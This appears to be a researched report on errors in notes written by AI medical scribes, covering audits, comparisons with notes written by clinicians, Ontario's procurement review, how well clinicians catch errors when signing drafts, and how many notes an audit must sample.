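*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial scribes, which found several errors that probably arose after speech recognition. Speech recognition may explain how Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an allergy drug. In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. Speech recognition didn't cause that error, because the scribe had received a finished transcript that included the correction. The same scribe often left out a diagnosis that the clinician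 had told the patient. It did so in both note templates that the researchers tried, so the product's note format is the most likely cause.

### One note in three

Fox's team works at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI. The team ran 142 consultations through the three scribes, mostly in August 2026. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians talking with actors who played patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40 itself. One scribe wrote two notes for each consultation, which brought the total to 565 notes.

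Language models did nearly all the checking. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, usually looking for one particular kind of failure. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared every proposed error with the full note and transcript. They were told to reject the error if the note was at all defensible, and a third model settled disagreements. This panel upheld 618 errors, which appeared in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3 percent).

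The findings include repeats, because different searches could turn up the same error. The number of distinct errors is somewhere between 265 and 530, depending on what counts as a repeat. These are the six largest groups:

| Kind of failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medications wrong or missing | 111 | 33 | A painkiller dose of up to two tablets became one tablet |
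| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The note had the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| Patient's account written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone consultation produced examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked appeared as performed |

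Some of these errors could harm patients. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

The errors in notes of telephone consultations most closely match the older ones. In ten consultations without a physical examination, two of the three scribes wrote up examination findings anyway. One clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. When Berdahl's observers did not see an examination, the resident might still have performed it out of their sight, but a physical examination cannot happen over the telephone. Fox and colleagues did not know how many of the other consultations took place remotely, so they give no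 rate for this failure.

The 31.3 percent figure has several weaknesses. The scribes had no patient record, whereas in a clinic the EHR would often supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified failure to 24.8 percent. All the consultations were simulations, and real ones are longer and messier. The team put traps, details that scribes tend to get wrong, in thirty of the consultations it wrote. These did not inflate the total, because only 18 percent of the notes on those consultations had a verified failure, compared with 43 percent of the notes on the British recordings.

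Clinicians checked only a small sample of the findings. A physician co-author accepted 20 of 21, and a clinician not otherwise involved in the study accepted 12 of 12. The two clinicians also accepted all 13 of the proposed errors that the panel had rejected, which were mixed in with the findings. Either the panel had rejected real errors, or clinicians tend to say yes when asked to confirm an error.

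### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

The panel's instructions affect the error rate far more than the missing patient records do. Fox and colleagues showed this with 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 proposed errors. They gave Claude Opus 5 the same evidence again with a more lenient instruction, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor. The share of proposed errors it upheld rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent.

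| Instruction | Reviewer | Share of proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: reject if the note is defensible | Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Strict | GPT-5.5 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Strict | Both, with a third model as tiebreaker | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Lenient: keep anything worth correcting | Claude Opus 5 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes could thus support the headline that about a quarter of AI notes contain errors, or that nearly all of them do.

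Neither figure is the true error rate. The lenient reviewer counted many matters of tidiness as errors, upholding 88.5 percent of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the strict panel upheld 4.3 percent. But the strict panel probably rejected some real errors, since the clinicians accepted 13 of the complaints it had rejected. Those 13 came from rejected complaints that the panel had rated important, so they are not typical of everything it rejected.

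The choice of reviewer also affects which errors look common. Under the same strict instruction, omissions made up 22 percent of the errors that Claude Opus 5 upheld and 34 percent of those that GPT-5.5 upheld. The panel's figure for all 565 notes was 23 percent, compared with 54 to 86 percent in earlier audits with human reviewers. Part of that gap probably comes from the reviewers rather than the scribes. The panel upheld a quarter of the proposed fabrications but only 6 percent of the proposed omissions. Reviewers can check a suspected fabrication against the transcript, but they have to use judgment to decide whether a missing fact belonged in the note. In 10 of 40 rejected omissions that the team sampled, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a doctor looking under the usual heading might not see it.

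Some results are closer together when they are counted in the same unit. The panel found at least one omission in 15.4 percent of notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated drafts of their own notes and found at least one omission in 18 percent.

The older error rates also depend on what counts as an error. If the Inspector General had also counted coding changes that did not affect the payment group, the error total for the 1988 Medicare records would have been nearly five times as large. In Berdahl's study, the share of symptom groups counted as confirmed varied by about 16 percentage points depending on how one stock sentence was treated.

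The intensive care reviewer used a different standard from Fox's panel, and nobody knows how many of those 521 errors the panel would have upheld. Finding errors in 31 percent of AI notes and 86 percent of copied intensive care notes therefore doesn't show that AI scribes are more accurate than residents.

The detection fraction has the same weakness, because the total number of errors depends on who defines an error. Suppose a doctor signing the 115 notes corrected 100 of the 134 errors that the strict panel upheld, and no others. She would have caught 75 percent of the errors by the strict standard, but 10 percent of the 1,023 errors by the lenient one.

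Comparisons within a single study are safer because the same standard applies to both sides, but they can still change with the standard. Under the strict instruction, the share of proposed errors that reviewers upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes switched ranks.

### Comparisons with notes written by people

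Fox's team did not have clinicians write notes on the same consultations, so the audit cannot show whether scribes make more errors than people do. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration compared the two by having 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Raters scored each note on ten qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness, without knowing who had written it.

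The human notes scored higher for every visit. For a patient with back pain, they averaged 43.8 points out of 50, and the AI notes averaged 20.3. The gaps were smaller for chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8), epocrates reports. The AI scribes fell further behind when there was background noise or the speakers wore masks, though the study had only one visit of each kind.

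Quality scores don't show how many errors a note contains, because an accurate note can lose points for poor organization and a note with gaps can still score well. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes of all six products it tested as good to excellent, but still found persistent omissions. Scores can also depend heavily on the rater. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes, scored on the scale that the VA researchers adapted, in which two ratings of the same note were almost unrelated. According to NEJM Clinician, the VA researchers had six raters score each note, which should even out some of these differences.

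Palm and colleagues compared Suki's AI notes with notes that specialists wrote from the same 97 recordings of real clinic visits from October 2024. When asked directly about hallucinations (invented content), reviewers reported them in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the human ones. They still preferred the AI note more often, by 47 to 39 percent, and rated the AI notes as more thorough.

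Suki's own staff took part in this study, but a bias toward the product would have made the gap look smaller. A bigger problem is that reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question, so one invented detail counted as much as ten. Only five physicians, one per specialty, wrote the human notes, so the 20 percent figure reflects their habits. Palm and colleagues also call their results "somewhat outdated" because language models have improved since 2024.

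In both comparisons, the clinicians wrote from recordings of visits they had not attended. They had no memory of the visit, but they also had no earlier note to copy forward and no examination of their own to exaggerate. Their notes therefore do not represent well the copied and templated notes that AI scribes are replacing. If ordinary notes contain more false entries than these did, AI scribes could do worse than the clinicians in both studies and still improve the record.

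*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, compared AI notes with clinicians' ordinary notes. In 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments, the AI notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle which notes are better, but the result shows how much the comparison can depend on which human notes researchers choose.

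### What Ontario's auditor found

Ontario's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, tested AI scribes before it approved 20 vendors to sell them to health-care providers. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the assessors' comments and found errors in the notes of all 20 approved vendors.

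| Problem | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 of 20 |

Some notes reported "no masses found", though nobody had discussed masses in the recordings. Others added referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests.

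These figures are shares of products, not of notes, so they do not show that scribes get the drug wrong in 60 percent of visits. Because every vendor had the same recordings, one drug name that was hard to make out could explain most of the 12 mistakes. But the test may have made the products look more accurate than they are. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises, without a live demonstration, and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. They only had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited.

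The errors had little effect on the approvals. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, or 4 percent, while a vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30 percent. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could score zero on it and still pass.

According to CP24 (2026), the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that doctors make the final decisions and stressed that the errors had come up in testing. But the evaluators had caught these errors before approval, and Supply Ontario approved the products anyway. That left doctors to catch errors in the notes, and the software did not require them to confirm that they had checked a note. The auditor recommended such a requirement, and Supply Ontario agreed to study whether it was feasible but refused to give accuracy more weight.

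Physicians who use AI scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' unverified statements about themselves is more troubling than the invented content. The two concerns overlap, because a buyer who doesn't measure accuracy independently has to rely on the vendor's claims about it.

### What carries over from the older record

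When an AI scribe records an examination that never happened, the entry looks just like one filled in by a template, so claims software, coders and auditors will miss it as they did before. Their ability to find errors depends on what they can see, not on who wrote the text. This is the part of the older evidence that applies most reliably to notes written by language models.

Most later readers still cannot check a note against its source. Some AI scribes do not keep the audio, and a doctor at another hospital would normally receive only the note. A false entry can then spread as far as the "PE" that doctors copied for nearly a decade.

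Omissions also remain hard to notice because, as Topaz points out, the rest of the note still reads coherently. Language models have the same difficulty as human readers. In a companion paper, Fox's team had models compare notes with transcripts. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognizing notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at recognizing notes with something missing. A hospital that replaces its human checkers with a model should therefore not expect the model to find omissions.

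The older error rates do not apply to AI scribes, which make errors differently. A template inserts the same sentence every time, so doctors can learn where the risky lines are, and software can mark copied text for them. All the wording in a scribe's draft is new. An invented detail can be oddly specific, such as pain "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". Fox and colleagues suspect that such precision makes a false statement look careful, though they did not test what doctors notice. Some inventions should be easier to catch than a template's "abdomen soft". For example, after a patient introduced himself as John Smith, one scribe described him as a 32-year-old woman. Doctors could catch errors in AI drafts more or less often than errors in templates, so researchers need to measure that rate separately.

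A scribe may also write different notes from the same conversation. The review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT-4, now an old model, wrote repeated notes on the same encounters with uneven accuracy. Investigators can usually reproduce a fault in an EHR rule with a test patient, and the repair then works for everyone. If a scribe invents an allergy once, a second run might produce a correct note, but that would not show that the problem has gone away. Testers therefore need to run the same recording many times and report how often each error appears.

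Vendors can change the model without telling anyone. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products, all of which change continuously. Wright's team at the Brigham found the edit that had stopped the lead-test alert by restoring old backup tapes, but a hospital that rents a scribe has no old copy of the model to restore. Any measured error rate may describe a version that no longer exists, so hospitals would have to repeat the measurement after every update, or at regular intervals if they don't know when updates happen.

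The recording is the one clear advantage over the older systems. It lets a reviewer compare the note with the conversation statement by statement, which Berdahl's team could do only by sending people into the room. When models do the comparison, it is also cheap. The audit of 565 notes cost about $530 in model fees, or less than a dollar a note. If hospitals kept the recordings, they could estimate how many errors clinicians miss when they sign notes, which almost none of the older studies could do.

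A transcript can also be wrong, and a reviewer who trusts it will repeat its mistakes. The one finding that the physician on Fox's team rejected concerned a passage marked as uncertain in the transcript. A recording also can't show whether a silent examination, such as one of Mrs. Keller's abdomen, took place. Doctors could partly solve this by saying what they find as they examine the patient, which would also give the scribe actual findings to record.

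## What clinicians catch when they review AI drafts

An AI scribe's draft enters the record when a doctor signs it, so the record's accuracy depends heavily on which errors the doctor notices while reading. Researchers can measure this by planting a known number of errors in drafts and calculating the fraction that reviewers correct.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. Aviation researchers described it first, but doctors are prone to it too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were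 correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Right suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so the gap between the columns overstates how much wrong ones reduced accuracy. Still, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Checking a note is a different clinical task. A mammogram gets a single rating while the image stays in view, but a note contains dozens of statements about a visit that is over. Fluent AI text might strengthen the bias, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

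Reviewers may also become less attentive when errors are rare. This idea comes from research on people who monitor reliable machines or search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, and it is unclear how strongly it applies to medical notes. *RadMatch* (2026) partly tested it by having four radiologists look for errors in radiology reports without knowing how many had been planted. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. Relative to the number planted, they did no worse when a report had few errors. But fewer than a tenth of their readings were of error-free reports, so they had no chance to get used to clean ones.

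A missing fact is hard to notice because nothing on the page points to it. The best measurement from a clinical task is in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Three clinicians compared AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the source text and highlighted important content missing from the summaries. In the 38 reviews they did without help, they found 50.4 percent of the omissions. They knew what to look for, had the source in front of them and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review, far longer than most doctors can spend checking a note.

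In another 37 reviews, software highlighted likely omissions for the clinicians. The share of important omissions that they highlighted themselves rose to 60.3 percent, but the increase could be due to chance. GPT-5 had classified which omissions were important, and clinicians do not always agree with its classifications or with each other, so the 50 percent figure is rough.

### Replies to patients' messages

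Doctors normally read drafts to get a task done, not to look for errors. An experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025, reproduced that situation. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington answered 18 messages from fictitious patients. Each message came with an AI draft that the physician could edit before sending.

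Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes significant errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

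Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error. Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterward, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use.

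The experiment had no group of physicians writing replies from scratch, so it does not show how many of these mistakes the drafts caused. Some physicians might have given outdated vaccination advice anyway. It seems less likely that 15 of 20 would have missed the child's ketoacidosis without a draft.

Biro's team suggested that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The experiment used only one error rate, so it cannot confirm that explanation. If the explanation is right, physicians would probably do worse in practice, because significant errors may be less common in real drafts than in the experiment, where 22 percent of drafts contained one. But physicians might read more carefully when the patient is a real person they know.

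The results also bear on whether omissions are especially hard for people to notice. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note that Biro's physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors, and cautiously conclude that language models, unlike human reviewers, have particular trouble detecting omissions. Four drafts are limited evidence, though. The physicians could also see the patient's message, so they only had to notice that the reply ignored a symptom described there. A doctor checking a visit note usually has no such text for comparison.

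Human review has worked much better on notes from speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other health care, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A doctor who dictated a note knows what should be in it, and a misheard word often makes nonsense of the sentence. An AI scribe composes its own sentences, and its errors usually read as smoothly as the rest of the note. Professional transcriptionists also correct many dictated notes, so doctors may not be responsible for the whole reduction.

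The radiologists in the *RadMatch* study also did better than Biro's physicians. In every group of reports with planted errors, they logged at least 60 percent as many errors as had been planted, though some of the logged errors may not have been the planted ones. They raised few false alarms, logging 3 errors in 32 readings of reports with none planted. Their only job was to find errors, while Biro's physicians were trying to answer messages. The tasks differ in too many other ways to say how much of the gap this explains, but clinicians signing drafts in routine work probably catch a smaller share of errors than people told to look for them.

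The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated 71 percent of the invented findings as insignificant. A doctor who leaves an invented detail in a note may therefore have seen it and decided it was harmless, and researchers who check only the final text would count it as missed.

### Notes graded by the doctors who saw the patients

The reviewers in these experiments had never met the patients. But for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Sandra Taylor and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, asked physicians to grade drafts about their own patients. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteers used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of them.

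| Kind of error | Notes | Share | Notes where it could cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Hallucination: something nobody said | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but recorded wrongly | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias against a group of patients | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but 22 percent of the hallucinations were potentially serious, compared with 11 percent of the omissions. One draft wrongly said that a patient had diabetes. Another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. A third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

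Nineteen notes (5.3 percent) had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft a day. Serious errors were about a quarter as common as the faulty drafts in Biro's experiment, so these doctors had more opportunity to become complacent.

The physicians' grades reflect only the errors they noticed. If a draft left out a symptom that the physician had also forgotten, the omission wasn't counted. Physicians also judged omissions by whether the draft lacked anything they would have included, so those who prefer short notes would report fewer. The similarity between this omission rate and the one that Fox and colleagues found may therefore be a coincidence.

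The volunteers were early adopters, and most graded fewer than the 20 notes the researchers had asked for. They also knew they were assessing the drafts for errors. In ordinary use, a doctor can sign a draft without answering any questions about it.

### Why the amount of editing does not measure detection

The scribe's vendor gave Taylor's team figures on how much physicians changed the drafts of 960 notes. Such figures are appealing for monitoring reviewers because software can calculate them for every note, without recordings or graders. Physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words, and averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. They left 143 notes (14.9 percent) untouched.

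How much a physician edits doesn't necessarily show how closely they read the drafts. The physician at 1.9 percent may have accepted drafts that were accurate, and the one at 69.3 percent may dislike the way the scribe writes. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot gave all 26 of their graded notes a perfect score. Yet in 21 notes with editing data, they changed a median of 34.4 percent of the words, about four times as much as the family doctors did. The graded and edited notes were not necessarily the same ones, but errors are unlikely to explain so much rewriting.

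Leaving a note untouched doesn't prove that a physician was careless either. The physicians had no concerns about 68 percent of the notes they graded, so all 143 untouched notes could have been free of errors.

Correcting a serious error may also take only a tiny edit. Suppose a 300-word note says that a test found "demyelination", a form of nerve damage, when the result was "null demyelination". A doctor who adds the missing word has changed about 0.3 percent of the note and removed a false diagnosis. Another doctor might rewrite 90 words to sound less stiff and leave the false diagnosis in place. The second doctor's editing score would be about 90 times as high.

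In Biro's study, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, but no more than 9 sent any one faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least four physicians edited the draft and still left the error in.

Editing time is no better a measure, because a long session could mean that the doctor is checking carefully or that the draft was poor. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and compared AI-drafted replies with real ones. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply.

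Taylor's team suggests watching for changes in the share of notes that doctors edit heavily or not at all. A doctor who used to edit nearly every draft and suddenly stops may have started skimming, or the vendor may have improved the scribe. Telling these explanations apart requires drafts whose errors are already known.

### A mistake that the reviewer found and saved anyway

A reviewer who finds an error can still fail to remove it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a case at a London GP practice that used Annie, an Anima Health tool that reads incoming documents and suggests a summary and codes for the patient's record. Staff are supposed to check each summary before filing it.

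The patient, a healthy man in his mid-20s, had gone to the hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary left out the tonsillitis and instead described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from coronary artery disease, and a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes the year before. It also listed drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the health service, said the staff member who processed the summary noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and accidentally saved the original version. The false diagnoses entered the man's record, and he later got a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes.

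He assumed the letter was an administrative error. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse questioned the diagnosis. He said he did not have diabetes, and they looked through his record together and found the AI summary. The patient's knowledge of his own health exposed the error, as in the case of the man whose "PE" had become a lung clot.

Noble called the case a one-off human error. That describes the last step fairly, but the reviewer had an error to deal with only because the tool had invented an entire medical history. The case also shows a gap in how researchers measure review. If they had asked the reviewer to mark errors, they would have counted this case as a success, because the reviewer found the error. The failure came afterward, so a test of the whole process has to check the record after the reviewer has finished.

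The harm appears to have been slight, partly because the patient was young, knew his own history and saw a nurse the next day. Another health service employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never realize anything was wrong.

### Errors that patients noticed

Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, began looking into AI scribes after patients told its local branches about errors in their records. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people volunteered. Several had found errors that a health professional had missed. One, who worked in health care, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo.

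The findings attracted wider attention at the end of August. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives further examples from the watchdog's warning. The "null demyelination" result was real, and the patient was told they had the condition. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. Another summary recorded a doctor telling a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

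These stories are good evidence that serious errors get past clinicians, but they cannot show how often. Patients have no story to tell about a mistake if the doctor corrects it before they see it, or if neither of them notices it. The collection was therefore bound to consist largely of errors that clinicians missed and patients caught, however often clinicians catch errors themselves. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether AI scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do, and one person wrote that a clinic letter had been more accurate than earlier ones.

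Many patients may also not know that there is an AI note to check. Of the 2,795 people in the poll with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90 percent were not aware of a scribe, though in many cases there may not have been one. In the same poll, 69 percent of adults said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the notes for accuracy.

### How far memory helps

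Defenders of review by signature can reply that the most worrying results come from reviewers who had no first-hand knowledge of the case. Biro's physicians had never spoken to the patients, and the staff member in London had only documents to work from. A doctor who has just talked with Mrs. Keller can compare the draft with their memory of what she said.

The grades from Davis support this up to a point. Physicians recognized advice they had never given and noticed that things they had discussed were missing, which a stranger reading only the note could not have done. Doctors reviewing notes from their own visits have this advantage, so we can't assume they miss two-thirds of the errors, as Biro's physicians did in messages. But the physicians at Davis had no recordings to check the notes against, so the share of errors they missed is unknown.

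Doctors' memories of a visit also fade and mix with memories of later visits. Half of the Davis physicians' assessments took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after, by which time a doctor may have seen many other patients. Using a scribe may also weaken the memory, because taking notes by hand helps clinicians think about what a patient has said. *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, from the University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute, warns that leaving this work to a scribe can reduce recall.

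When a patient and doctor need an interpreter, the doctor remembers the interpreter's version of what the patient said, so memory alone would not be enough to catch the interpreter's errors in an AI draft. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits that contained 20 interpreter errors. One product carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. For the ten errors in translating what patients had said, the figures were 8 and 10. In one visit, the interpreter left out the patient's remark about not hearing well. A doctor who did not speak the patient's language could remember that visit perfectly and still find nothing wrong with a note that omitted the hearing problem. The researchers did not test whether doctors would catch such errors.

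Even an accurate memory of the visit helps only if the doctor checks each line of the draft against it. Berdahl's team observed emergency residents who had been in the room with their patients but still signed notes listing many examinations that the observers could not confirm.

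## Ways to supervise automated records that do not rely on a signature

A signed note can still list examinations that nobody saw, so a hospital that wants to know whether its AI notes are accurate needs evidence other than the signature. It also has to decide how accurate the notes must be.

### The standard to meet

One view is that AI notes need only be no worse than the notes they replace. Without an AI note, the patient's record would be written by a busy doctor, with much of it copied. If an AI scribe made serious errors in 5 percent of its notes and doctors made them in 8 percent of theirs, a hospital that rejected the scribe would be choosing the more dangerous records.

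It may not be hard for automated records to be more accurate than human notes. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts, some of which a doctor might reasonably leave out. Other discrepancies included a guess about a bruise recorded as a definite diagnosis.

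The opposing view is that a poor human record does not excuse a poor automated one, because a machine repeats the same fault across many patients. A doctor who records throat exams she never did misleads readers only about her own patients. An automated scribe whose note format drops diagnoses can drop them for every doctor who uses it, from the first day. At the VA, one coding error left wrong drug numbers in the data of about 120,000 patients. Repeated errors also don't cancel out as scattered ones can, and they may all affect the same group, such as patients who need an interpreter. But a shared fault can often be fixed once for everyone, so finding it can protect far more patients than spending the same time correcting one doctor.

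Human notes can also repeat an error across doctors when those doctors use the same template. Comparing AI notes with ordinary ones is the right way to decide whether to introduce an AI scribe, provided that somebody checks both against recordings. The hospital should keep checking after that, because a scribe that makes fewer errors than doctors on average could still get one drug wrong every time. It therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of serious error, and should check that no group of patients has much less accurate notes than the rest.

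### Blocking bad entries and watching for changes

Software can stop some errors before anyone has to notice them. The VA's old record system rejected orders it could not deliver, while its replacement accepted them and hid them. An AI scribe could similarly leave the examination section blank after a telephone appointment, which would prevent the invented examinations that two of three scribes wrote up after such calls. It could also flag any allergy in the draft that appears in neither the transcript nor the patient's allergy list.

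Blocking needs a reliable fact to check against, such as the type of appointment. The best evidence for blocking comes from orders, where making clinicians re-enter the patient's identification reduced wrong-patient events. Blocking can also delay care, as the Defense Health Agency feared. In Newcastle, letters went unsent because software held them back without telling anyone who could release them. Blocking would not help with the line about Mrs. Keller's abdomen, because a doctor could well have examined her abdomen at an ordinary visit.

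A hospital can also watch for outputs that stop or shift, as the Brigham did by counting alerts. For a scribe, it could track the average number of diagnoses per note, the share of notes that list an allergy, and the share of telephone visits with examination findings. A sudden change would be a reason to read some notes and ask the vendor whether it had updated the model. The evidence for this method comes from alerts rather than scribes. In both uses, the method misses errors that have been present from the start, such as a scribe leaving out diagnoses since its first day, because the counts stay steady.

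When someone finds a fault, the hospital needs to know which notes it affected. The VA could not tell whose drug data were incomplete, so it had to treat everyone who might be affected as at risk. *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* (2026), an opinion article in Digital Health, argues for recording where each output came from so that staff can find every record a flaw affected. For a scribe, this would have to include the version of the model that wrote each note.

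### How many notes to sample

A hospital can check for errors that look normal, such as invented examinations, by having someone compare a random sample of signed notes with their recordings. This is the most direct way to find them, at least when the recording can show whether the events in the note happened.

Suppose that 1 percent of notes contain a wrong drug dose. If a reviewer catches every such error, the chance of finding none in *n* notes is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5 percent at 299 notes. A reviewer who catches only half of the errors finds one in 0.5 percent of notes, and so must read 598 notes to reach the same threshold.

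| Share of notes with the error | Notes needed, perfect reviewer | Notes needed, reviewer who catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These samples give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, but measuring how common the error is takes many more notes. Estimating a rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 notes, even with a perfect reviewer. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that a model update has doubled the rate from 1 to 2 percent, a clinic needs about 2,300 notes from each version. Few small clinics could review that many alone, so they would have to pool their results. A larger sample does not help if the reviewer cannot see the error at all.

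Reviewers can check fewer notes by sampling the visits where errors are most likely. Suppose 2 percent of visits involve an interpreter and half of the notes on those visits contain an interpreter's error. The error is then in 1 percent of all notes. To have at least a 95 percent chance of finding an example, a reviewer would need to read 299 random notes from the whole clinic, but only five from visits with an interpreter. These visits are a realistic place to look because both products tested in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* copied more than half of the planted errors into their notes. The reviewer would need to understand both languages.

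The sample has to come from all signed notes, and doctors should not know in advance which notes it will include. The physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* graded 356 notes, more than the 299 in the table. But they were volunteers who relied on memory and knew they were grading.

In an experiment described earlier, clinicians spent 11.4 minutes comparing each AI summary with its sources. At that pace, an audit of 598 notes would take about 114 hours. Review by signature also takes time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or 90 minutes a day for a doctor with 20 patients. The audit would take about as much time as a group of 50 such doctors spends on ordinary editing in a day and a half.

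### Testing the reviewers

The arithmetic depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches, which a hospital can measure only by giving reviewers drafts with a known number of errors. According to Fox and colleagues, published figures for human reviewers range from about 25 to 92 percent, depending on the task and on whether the reader had the source document. A hospital therefore cannot use a published figure and would have to plant errors in its own drafts.

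The share of planted errors caught could also be used to correct an audit's error count. If a reviewer catches half of the planted errors and finds 6 real ones in a sample, the best estimate of the true number in that sample is 12. But a small test measures the catch rate only roughly. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true rate from about 30 to 70 percent. With 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40 and 60 percent.

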